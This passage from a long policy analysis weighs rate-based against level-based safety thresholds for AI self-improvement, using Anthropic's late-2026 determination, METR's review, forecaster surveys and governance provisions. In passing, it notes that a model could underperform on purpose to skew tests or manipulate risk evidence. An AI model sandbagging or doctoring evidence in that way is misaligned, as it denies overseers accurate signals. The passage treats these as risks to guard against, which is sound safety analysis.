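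Dprkay's best guess is that the pace is now about double the old rate, but was closer to one and a half times that rate for much of 2026. That would reconcile Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5, which put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, with METR's judgement of "about twice" at the end of October. It would also mean that the acceleration was growing, which is the subject of the last condition of Anthropic's threshold. Dprkay concedes that the pattern might be noise that happens to match what people already expected. That can't be ruled out, because the data cover only a handful of models and the error bars are wide.

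### November 9 and 10: a model below the threshold, a company above it

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to meeting the level test, which is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

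The next day, Anthropic filed the second amendment to its registration statement. It announced that it had determined, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, that it met the threshold. Anthropic removed the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but kept its November 2 admission that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration in time.

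Zinner argues that both documents can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. This is correct but incomplete. Suppose Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.8 times the baseline, and the company forecasts 2.3 times once its next models are finished (both figures are invented). The observed pace would not meet the threshold, but the forecast pace would.

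Even so, the two statements fit together awkwardly. A rate threshold applies to progress across several models, so it isn't obvious what it means for one model to meet or miss it. The policy also has a single test, which a company can meet by either observing or expecting a doubling. If Anthropic was expecting a doubling on November 10, it was presumably expecting one the day before. Someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position.

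Five days before Anthropic's determination, METR estimated that progress had already roughly doubled. Anthropic could have cited that estimate as an observed doubling, but it relied on a forecast instead. The literal reading of the two baselines would explain this, because METR's central figures imply a counterfactual speed-up of only about 1.7. Anthropic may also have doubted that the evidence was strong enough, since it wrote that it was still assessing the underlying data.

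It is unclear whether METR's work prompted the decision. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. But METR's staff had by then spent eleven weeks inside the company, so the two groups had plenty of time to share findings.

Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic promised to publish more soon on "overall trends in acceleration".

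### Is further acceleration likely?

The threshold is met only if there is a doubling and Anthropic thinks the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Commentators disagreed more about the second condition than the first.

Cotra thought a simple extrapolation, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next, pointed to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz was similarly alarmed but less surprised, and thought anyone who drastically revised their expectations after reading METR's report had misjudged the earlier evidence. METR had seen no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this, and Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks.

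Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious and divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating, even with a fixed amount of computing power, only if the three steps together are strong enough.

The METR report changed Davidson's view of the first step most, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seemed to have produced far more research labour than Davidson had expected. A shortage of computing power for experiments would matter at the second step. If extra labour were almost useless without faster growth in computing power, Anthropic's pace could hardly have doubled while its training computation grew no faster than before. The doubling therefore counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck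 argument. It doesn't test the more moderate version, which Davidson finds more plausible, in which computing power limits progress only once progress is several times faster than today.

Davidson also points out that if AI contributed little to the recent speed-up, then either other inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments, grew much faster, or each unit of research effort has been producing more progress than people thought. The second possibility would strengthen the last step of the loop, so doubting AI's contribution so far isn't necessarily a reason to expect slower progress once AI does contribute.

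Davidson thought the evidence favoured accelerating progress but could "still go either way". This is a reasonable reading of the public evidence, and it makes the last condition the weakest part of the public case for Anthropic's determination. Progress that has doubled in speed once could continue at the new speed for years. Anthropic has more information than Davidson, including its own forecasts, but it acknowledges in its filing that it has a record of misjudging its trend.

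Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI performs. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If so, Anthropic's level test, the replacement of its whole research staff, would become relevant roughly a year after the determination on the rate. The projection is uncertain because the data series is short and the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate.

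METR returned to the subject on November 20, when Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their results cover only public models, so they can't confirm or refute a determination that depends on models Anthropic hasn't yet released.

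## Which kind gives earlier and more reliable warning?

When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its rate threshold, its newest model still seemed far from being able to replace the company's researchers. The rate threshold gave the earlier warning, but only because Anthropic had set its level threshold so high. The 2025 policy had used a lower level, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, which the company was already struggling to rule out in February.

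Comparing the two kinds of threshold involves how often a company would miss a crossing or raise a false alarm, as well as lead time. A change that brings earlier warning usually makes false alarms more common.

### How much time is left after an alert?

Suppose a company places an alert some distance below a dangerous level. Let M be the number of months that progress at the baseline rate would take to cover that distance. If progress runs at k times the baseline, and the company takes d months to notice that a model has passed the alert, the time left is

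M / k − d.

The table applies this to an alert threshold set one year of progress, at the baseline rate, below the dangerous level. In the last column, the company tests its models every three months, and a model passes the alert threshold just after a test.

| Pace | Time left if the company notices at once | Time left after a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | 12 months | 9 months |
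| double | 6 months | 3 months |
| fivefold | 2.4 months | none |

At five times the baseline pace, the model reaches the dangerous level about 18 days before the next test. The pace may also keep rising after the alert. If it starts at double the baseline and doubles again every six months, the model reaches the dangerous level in about four and a half months instead of six.

A company can compensate by setting the alert further ahead of the danger. To get 18 months' notice when progress is twice as fast as the baseline, it needs a margin of three years of progress at the baseline pace. But a model that far from the danger may show no sign of it on any test, so the company could struggle to choose which ability should trigger the alert.

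Rate thresholds use up warning time in a different way, because progress has to speed up before anyone can measure the faster rate. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires progress at five times the old pace for "several months". If that means six months, the company's models make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace before they meet the condition. This assumes that progress jumps straight to the fivefold rate. If the pace instead climbs steadily to that rate over a year, the models make another 36 months' worth of progress during that year, for a total of 66 months' worth in 18 calendar months.

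A twofold threshold would help a lot on the same path, where the pace reaches double after three months. If the company needs five more months of data to be confident that it has, its models will have made about 19 months' worth of progress by then. That is far less than 66 months' worth, but still more than the whole one-year margin in the table.

### The case for rates

The simplest argument for measuring the rate of capability gains is that without it, a company cannot tell whether an alert based on capability level still gives a year's notice or only six months.

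A rate threshold also doesn't require anyone to guess which ability will speed up research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises an earlier forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to noticeably faster progress, partly because AI had turned out to be useful for AI research at a lower level of capability than expected. A level threshold based on the earlier forecast would have been too high, but a rate threshold would still have worked because it counts faster progress whatever ability produced it.

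This matters most if people remain involved in the research. METR objected to Anthropic's February report that research could speed up enormously before AI fully automated it. A company whose only threshold was full automation would get no warning of the speedup.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a more theoretical argument, using a reproduction number like the one in epidemiology. Better AI makes further research more productive, but further progress also gets harder. If the first effect outweighs the second, the number is above 1 and each improvement leads to a larger one. If the number is below 1, the effects of an improvement fade. The paper concludes that self-amplifying progress begins when an AI system crosses this boundary, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence".

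If that is right, no test of a single model can locate the boundary, because it also depends on how hard the remaining research problems are. A twofold rate threshold doesn't locate it either, because the rate of progress could double and stay there with a reproduction number below 1, or progress could already be self-sustaining at only 1.3 times the baseline rate. Anthropic's requirement that further acceleration seem likely is the part of its threshold that comes closest to describing the boundary, but it is also the hardest part to check.

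How much this matters depends on what happens after AI research is fully automated. Cotra (2026) sets out the main views in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. On the "fast takeoff" view, automated AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months. On the "slow" view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and power stations, so the change takes years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

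A company that waits for full automation has months to prepare if takeoff is fast and years if it is slow. An earlier warning from a rate threshold therefore matters most to people who expect a fast takeoff. Sceptics have little reason to object to a rate threshold, since they expect AI progress to stay well below the large multiple of its old pace that would trigger it.

### The case for levels

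The case against relying on rates is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected harm from each kind of misuse as

number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success.

In a hypothetical case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 2% of them and do $5 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $100 million a year, and a model that raises the success rate to 4% doubles it. This harm doesn't depend on how quickly the model acquired its skill, so a company that watched only the rate of progress would miss the danger if progress was steady.

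For automated AI research, the same paper proposes a rate threshold, because this danger has no single route to harm and could make many others worse. The procedure is to quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a model breaks that trend. Using levels for some dangers and a rate for this one seems right. But the third step needs care, because one unusually large model can break a trend without any lasting change in pace.

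Another advantage of level-based thresholds is that a company can test a model before releasing it, and sometimes before using it widely, whereas a measured rate of progress lags behind the research that produced it. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the rate threshold by July 15. If they had, the company's determination on November 10 came almost four months later. At double the earlier pace, that gap would contain nearly eight months' worth of progress.

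Level-based alerts have a longer practical record than rate-based ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. These cases show that companies can act on a level before they have proof that a model has reached it. They don't establish how accurate the alerts were, because a company that adds safeguards in time may never learn whether it needed them.

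### Does research ability predict acceleration?

If a model's research ability reliably predicted faster progress, a company could use a level threshold as an early sign of the rate. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked forecasters about this connection. The study surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters" who had excellent records on general questions but were not AI experts.

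The main question was how likely AI progress was to run at three times its earlier pace for two years, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from early 2018 to early 2024. By Anthropic's estimate, effective compute grew 35-fold a year over those six years, so it would have to grow by a factor of at least 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, in two years.

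Models that far apart are hard to compare because no benchmark suits both. METR's definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value using benchmarks and other evidence. The forecasters then gave new estimates, assuming AI had reached certain levels of research ability.

| Assumption | Experts' estimate | Superforecasters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
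| none | 20% (median) | 8% (median) |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% (median) | 18% (median) |
| a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | more likely than not | some much more sceptical |

Neither group thought it would be significantly informative if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills. Many participants expected AI to saturate the test by 2027. One said that RE-Bench didn't capture novelty or open-ended planning well, and that both might be important for speeding up AI research.

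METR concluded that seeing whether AI could compete on the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. When the groups assumed it could, the gap between their median forecasts shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. Both groups then put the chance of a threefold acceleration at about one in five, so by their own estimates, a company that treated success on the projects as proof that one was coming would usually be wrong.

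Such a level could still be a useful early warning, because a one-in-five chance of such rapid progress justifies some preparation. The results suggest a trade-off between early and reliable signs. The ability to do day-long tasks comes first but is weak evidence of such progress. The experts consider the ability to replace researchers much more informative, but the acceleration may have started by the time AI systems can do that.

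The groups disagreed far more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, using measures such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher figures when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. So people would still disagree about how dangerous a rate was even if they could measure it perfectly reliably.

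These figures are suggestive at best because they come from only 18 participants. METR noted that the experts were not representative of the field, that some estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, and that some participants may have misunderstood the definitions. The 2029 deadline has not passed, so nobody knows yet which group was closer.

### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". Acting on an expected doubling can leave much more time than waiting to observe one. If the margin is one year at the original pace, a company that foresees a doubled pace has six months left when a model passes the alert, but a company that has to watch the faster pace for five months before adjusting its plans has only one month left.

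That helps only if the forecasts are good, and the recent record is poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The error is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the best earlier models had collectively solved three. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

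People who follow AI research closely have made similar mistakes about the rate. Lifland and colleagues, who are professional AI timeline forecasters, called the acceleration that METR reported in November "very unexpected". Until then, the one who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They roughly define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Greenblatt had also expected a much smaller speed-up.

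In all these cases, progress was faster than the forecasters expected. If companies make the same mistake, a threshold that relies on forecasts will fail to give warning more often than it raises a false alarm. This is a good reason to keep the "observe" half of Anthropic's wording, since a company that fails to foresee a doubling can still act once it appears in the data.

Companies have better information than outside forecasters. They know what they are about to train, how much computing power it will use and how their unfinished models are performing. However, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration until afterwards, and Zinner quotes its acknowledgement that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A forecast that extends an old trend will miss a change of pace until that change appears in the data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting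 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the field as a whole lacks real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains.

It also matters how likely a doubling has to be before a company "expects" it. Anthropic's policy sets neither a probability nor a date. The ordinary meaning of the word is probably "more likely than not", and that is too strict for an early warning. Suppose that unnecessary precautions cost 1 unit, that failing to take necessary ones costs 9, and that p is the probability of a doubling. Waiting is worse than acting if

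9 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 10%. At 30%, a company would not normally say that it expected a doubling, but by this calculation it should already be taking precautions. If the response was as costly as the danger it prevented, the cut-off would rise to 50%. A better rule would therefore name a probability for each response, and a period, such as the next 12 months.

A company could also record its forecast for each model before training finishes and compare it with the result. Over a few generations, the company would learn whether its forecasts tended to be too low, and by how much.

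### Requiring either test, or both

A company can act when either a level test or a rate test raises an alarm, as Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to do, or only when both do. The choice depends on how often each test misses a danger or raises a false alarm.

Suppose both tests look for the same danger from automated research. When the danger is real, the level test misses it 20% of the time and the rate test 30% of the time. When there is no danger, they give false alarms 10% and 20% of the time. (All these rates are invented.) If the errors are independent, an "either" rule misses the danger only when both tests do:

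0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

But it also gives a false alarm whenever one of the tests does:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%.

A "both" rule reverses the pattern, missing the danger 44% of the time but giving a false alarm only 2% of the time. Anterola and colleagues use the same two formulas for cyberattacks. An intruder may get in through either a deceptive email or a software flaw, but then has to succeed at every later stage. They acknowledge that their model leaves out correlation between stages.

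Level and rate tests often share the same evidence, so their errors can be correlated. A saturated benchmark can hide both a new ability and a faster pace of progress. A model that underperforms on purpose lowers both its test scores and the slope of the index. If a company trains its models to do well on particular tests, both the level and the rate look too high. The same employees may also interpret both results, under the same commercial pressure.

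Suppose half of the level test's errors come from problems that also cause errors in the rate test. These shared problems then cause both tests to miss the danger in 10% of dangerous cases and to give a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. Each test's overall error rate stays the same, and the tests' other errors remain independent.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, shared errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, shared errors |
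|---|---|---|---|---|
| level alone | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| rate alone | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| either | 6% | 12% | 28% | 24% |
| both | 44% | 38% | 2% | 6% |

The "either" rule now misses twice as many dangers, and the "both" rule gives nearly three times as many false alarms. A second test therefore adds most when it uses different evidence from the first. For example, a company could judge the level by grading real research projects by hand, and the rate from an index that contains none of those projects.

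The rarity of the danger also affects how seriously a company should take an alarm. Suppose the danger is real at one review in ten and errors are again independent. About 27% of alarms are then real under the "either" rule, compared with about 76% under the "both" rule. A company could reasonably use both rules, responding to an "either" alarm with modest measures, such as more frequent tests, and halting development only after a "both" alarm.

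Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm every three months, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in three years, assuming the results are independent. Repetition also makes misses less serious, because the next test may catch what the last one missed. The warning then comes three months late, which at a doubled pace allows as much progress as six months at the old pace. Repetition doesn't help if the test misses the danger for the same reason each time.

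Meeting either the level test or the rate test is enough to reach Anthropic's threshold, but the rate test has three conditions that must all hold: a doubling, automation as a plausible cause, and likely further acceleration. If the company recognised each condition nine times out of ten when it was true, and its errors were independent, it would recognise all three only 73% of the time. The extra conditions make false alarms less likely, which would be more valuable if the threshold triggered a halt. For an early warning, the greater chance of missing a real case probably outweighs that benefit.

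### A tripwire on time horizons

OpenAI's critic proposed replacing the fivefold rate with a halt when a model's 50% time horizon passes two months, or about 330 working hours. This is appealing because time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a company can estimate the time left before a halt by counting the remaining doublings. It could place an alert two doublings lower, at about 82 hours, which would give seven months' notice if the doubling time is three and a half months.

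The amount of warning this kind of level-based tripwire gives still depends on the rate of progress, so someone has to track the rate as well. If the rate doubled, the seven months of warning would shrink to three and a half.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which tasks to use. Redwood Research estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's suite, and finds a factor well above 100 plausible. The author had expected a factor of only about 4. A model with a 16.5-hour horizon on METR's suite could therefore already have a 330-hour horizon on the easier tasks. At the usual doubling time, the choice between these two sets of tasks moves the tripwire by

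log₂(20) × 3.5 ≈ 15 months.

A factor of 100 would move it by nearly two years.

The critic's two months represented the time needed to write a conference paper. Much of that work, such as finding a question worth answering, is hard to check automatically, so a model could pass 330 hours on well-specified tasks long before it could write such a paper. If passing 330 hours served only as an early alert, this would do little harm, but if it were a reason to halt development, it could be a damaging false alarm. The forecasters in METR's pilot study also considered open-ended projects, which are closer to what the critic had in mind, but few such projects exist as tests, and people have to grade the results.

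Any company that adopts this tripwire would need to fix the tasks and the rules for scoring cheating in advance. Otherwise, a change to METR's task suite could move an unchanged model across the threshold. At present, the tripwire is more promising as one of several alerts than as the only condition for stopping.

### Margins in months

A fixed margin on a capability scale gives less notice as progress speeds up. The obvious alternative is to set the margin in calendar time. If safeguards take L months to build, the company acts when

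(C\* − C) / C′ ≤ L,

where C\* is the dangerous level, C is the current capability and C′ is the current monthly pace. This combines level and rate in one number. Unlike an "either" or "both" rule, it allows a faster pace to make up for a lower level.

Suppose the dangerous level is 150 points on an invented index, and safeguards take 18 months to put in place. The company has to act at 135 points if capability grows by 10 points a year, and at 120 if it grows by 20.

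But a margin in months can still give warning too late if progress accelerates. If the pace doubles when the model is at 130 points, the company has 12 months left but needs 18, so it should have started at 120 points. To avoid this, it would have to base the margin on the fastest pace it considers plausible and start at 120 points even while progress was slow. If the acceleration never came, it would have started safeguards earlier than necessary.

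The calculation also requires an estimate of the distance to a danger, which companies have struggled to make. A year after adopting its sixfold buffer in effective compute, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might be needed later.

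Errors in estimating a model's distance from the dangerous level and its pace of improvement can compound. A model that is 10 to 20 points below that level and improving at 20 to 40 points a year could reach it in anything from three months to a year. A cautious company would plan for three months. Even a range this wide is more useful for planning than knowing only that the model has not crossed the threshold, because the company can compare it with the time needed to put safeguards in place.

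### Earlier thresholds that are easier to measure

Anthropic has yet to set the earlier or more easily measured thresholds that its policy suggests. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, describes some possible levels by asking what would happen if a company removed its people or its AI:

- Adequacy is the first point at which AI could make any research progress without people, however slowly.
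- Parity is the first point at which removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would make research faster.

Cotra places full automation slightly beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In April 2026 she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and parity might follow a couple of years later.

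Adequacy comes early but would be a poor threshold. As Cotra points out, nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just manage it, so a company wouldn't easily notice when AI first became able to do it. Parity looks more useful, because it falls in the gap Anthropic's policy leaves between ordinary assistance and replacing the whole staff. It is still hard to measure, because no company will remove all its researchers to see what happens. But a company could leave a few small projects entirely to AI for a month and give similar projects to people without AI for comparison.

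Other candidates are simpler to count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete, and how widely companies use autonomous agents in critical or safety-relevant work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects on progress and human oversight, and recommends prioritizing those that companies and researchers have neglected.

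The easiest things to count are often the least informative. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code without becoming eight times as productive, so a threshold based on code would have exaggerated the change in productivity. Measures of how much authority people have given to AI seem more promising. If agents start choosing which experiments to run, or approving changes to the systems that monitor them, a company can record this the same day, without waiting for a benchmark or estimating a slope. This wouldn't prove that research had sped up, but it would be an easily obtained reason to test more often, and the company could set the threshold before it knew what the next model could do.

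## Can outsiders check a threshold, and what follows once it is crossed?

Anyone who pays for access to a released model can test its abilities. Epoch AI and academic groups do this routinely, so if a company understates what a model can do, outsiders can publish the evidence. A company's rate of progress is much harder to check from outside, because its best models may be unreleased, only its own staff know when they finished each one, and its forecasts stay in internal documents.

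Public remarks about acceleration give outsiders little help in checking a threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that on November 29 Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. This might bear on the company's acceleration threshold, which requires AI use to have substantially sped up progress. But outsiders can't tell from the remark how large the speed-up was or which period the company was comparing it with.

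### What a check would need

| What the checker wants to know | Data needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help make weapons or hack systems? (level) | the model, a version that doesn't refuse, skilled testers | partly public |
| Can it replace Anthropic's research staff? (level) | the best internal model, real research projects, the cost of the model and of the staff | the company |
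| Does it help OpenAI's researchers as much as a mid-career assistant would? (level) | records of their work now and in 2024 | the company |
| Has the pace doubled? (rate) | scores and completion dates for several generations, including unreleased models | mostly the company |
| Did AI cause it? (rate) | computing power for training and experiments, headcount, records of AI use, interviews | the company |
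| Does the company expect a doubling? (rate) | forecasts for unfinished models, and the reasons for them | the company |

Level-based thresholds are easiest for outsiders to check when they concern weapons or hacking. Those for AI research also depend on internal information. An outsider could find that a model does excellent research and still not know whether it could replace Anthropic's staff at less than five times their cost.

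Outside tests can also come too late, because a model may have sped up a company's research for months before its release.

Checking a rate doesn't take an especially large team. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, so repeating it every quarter at three companies would take six or seven full-time staff. Getting the companies to share their records is harder.

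### Is the reason for redaction a good one?

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It could also freely share its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason applies strongly to evidence about *how* AI speeds up research, such as which tasks researchers hand over to agents or which training methods work best. Publishing such evidence to prove that one company had accelerated could let rivals copy its methods and accelerate too, which is the danger that a rate threshold is supposed to warn about.

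The reason for redacting is much weaker for totals. A rival that learns a company's pace has risen 1.9-fold still doesn't know how to match it, although it may decide to invest more in trying. Redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the choice of what to remove.

A sensible compromise is to show outside reviewers nearly everything and let them judge the redactions. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers receive a Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions, and publish their view of whether the public version reasonably balances secrecy and transparency. They can't have a financial interest in the company. They must protect confidential details, such as a model's size, but are otherwise free to criticise.

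The policy requires such a review only if the public report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's own conclusion therefore helps determine whether a review of that conclusion is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, can also request a review at any time, and METR reviewed the August report before Anthropic had declared that any model crossed the threshold.

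The November determination exposed a gap in this rule, because it was based on what Anthropic expected from future models and not on any current one. If the rule is read literally, a report covering only current models might still not need an outside review. Anthropic may well commission one anyway, but it would be safer for the rule to require a review when the company makes such a determination, as well as when it reaches a finding about a single model.

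Reviews also need to be quick. The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. METR published its review of the August report after nearly twelve weeks. If the pace of progress doubled, that much time would bring about as much progress as five and a half months did before.

### Who decides?

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Trust, which must approve the report only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' AI. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

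OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left approval of response plans to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

In each case, the company that would pay for stronger safeguards decides whether it needs them. Outside evaluators can embarrass the company but can't overrule it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing METR's monitoring with banking supervision, because banking regulators are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. Securities law is a partial exception, and Anthropic was more forthcoming in its November filing to investors than in the system card it had published the day before.

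### What each company has to do

| Threshold for AI research | Security | Monitoring and alignment | Halt to development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers | logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments | no |
| OpenAI, High | controls at its High standard | a report on safeguards against misalignment | no |
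| OpenAI, Critical | controls at a Critical standard | same report | yes, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Level 3 recommended | remaining risk must be acceptable before release or high-risk internal use | no |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Level 4 recommended | same | no |

Only OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for a halt, so none of these provisions would require a company to stop merely because its progress had doubled or tripled.

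Anthropic's entry in the table is its own plan. Its policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also intends its own testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

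The industry-wide recommendations set out results for developers to achieve. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because AI might by then do much of the risk analysis, the developer should consider whether models have manipulated the evidence.

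A company could carry out Anthropic's whole plan and still fall short of the recommendations. For example, it might complete an ambitious security project, yet a determined state could still steal its models. Anthropic describes many of its detailed goals as public targets rather than hard commitments and, according to GovAI, says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic is at least candid in the new policy about what it will not promise, but that is little comfort to people who had counted on the old one. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold in November did not oblige Anthropic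 to stop anything.

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down in some ways. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety and security. These are substantial steps, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. A later threshold crossing, at Anthropic or elsewhere, need not lead to similar steps.

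### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic has made three commitments that depend on its rivals:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary.
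- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when the race is close and one rival is careless, which is probably when a delay would matter most. The present situation is similar. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence of a safe lead. Its commitment to match its competitors no longer applies if even one of them is careless. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and in the policy it promises to "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

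OpenAI's clause lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI has also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause less of a loophole, but it suits AI research poorly because a rival could accelerate its research dangerously by using a model internally without releasing it.

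Anthropic defends its approach as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. When Anthropic made this argument, it conceded that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

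The argument is reasonable against a long pause by one company. It is less convincing as a reason not to promise any delay, because Anthropic has now accepted a six-week delay without waiting for anyone else. Every company can also make this argument about the others, so all of them could carry on even if each sincerely preferred that everyone slow down.

Critics also doubt that a company should race to set a good example. Amodei argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, but admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Karpf thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei's worries did not delay the company's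 stock-market listing.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. If each company hides evidence about its pace and safeguards, none can establish that the others are being careful, and commitments that depend on such evidence will rarely take effect. Outside reviewers with access to several companies could help by confirming that each had met a standard without revealing its methods to the others. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

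### What the law already requires

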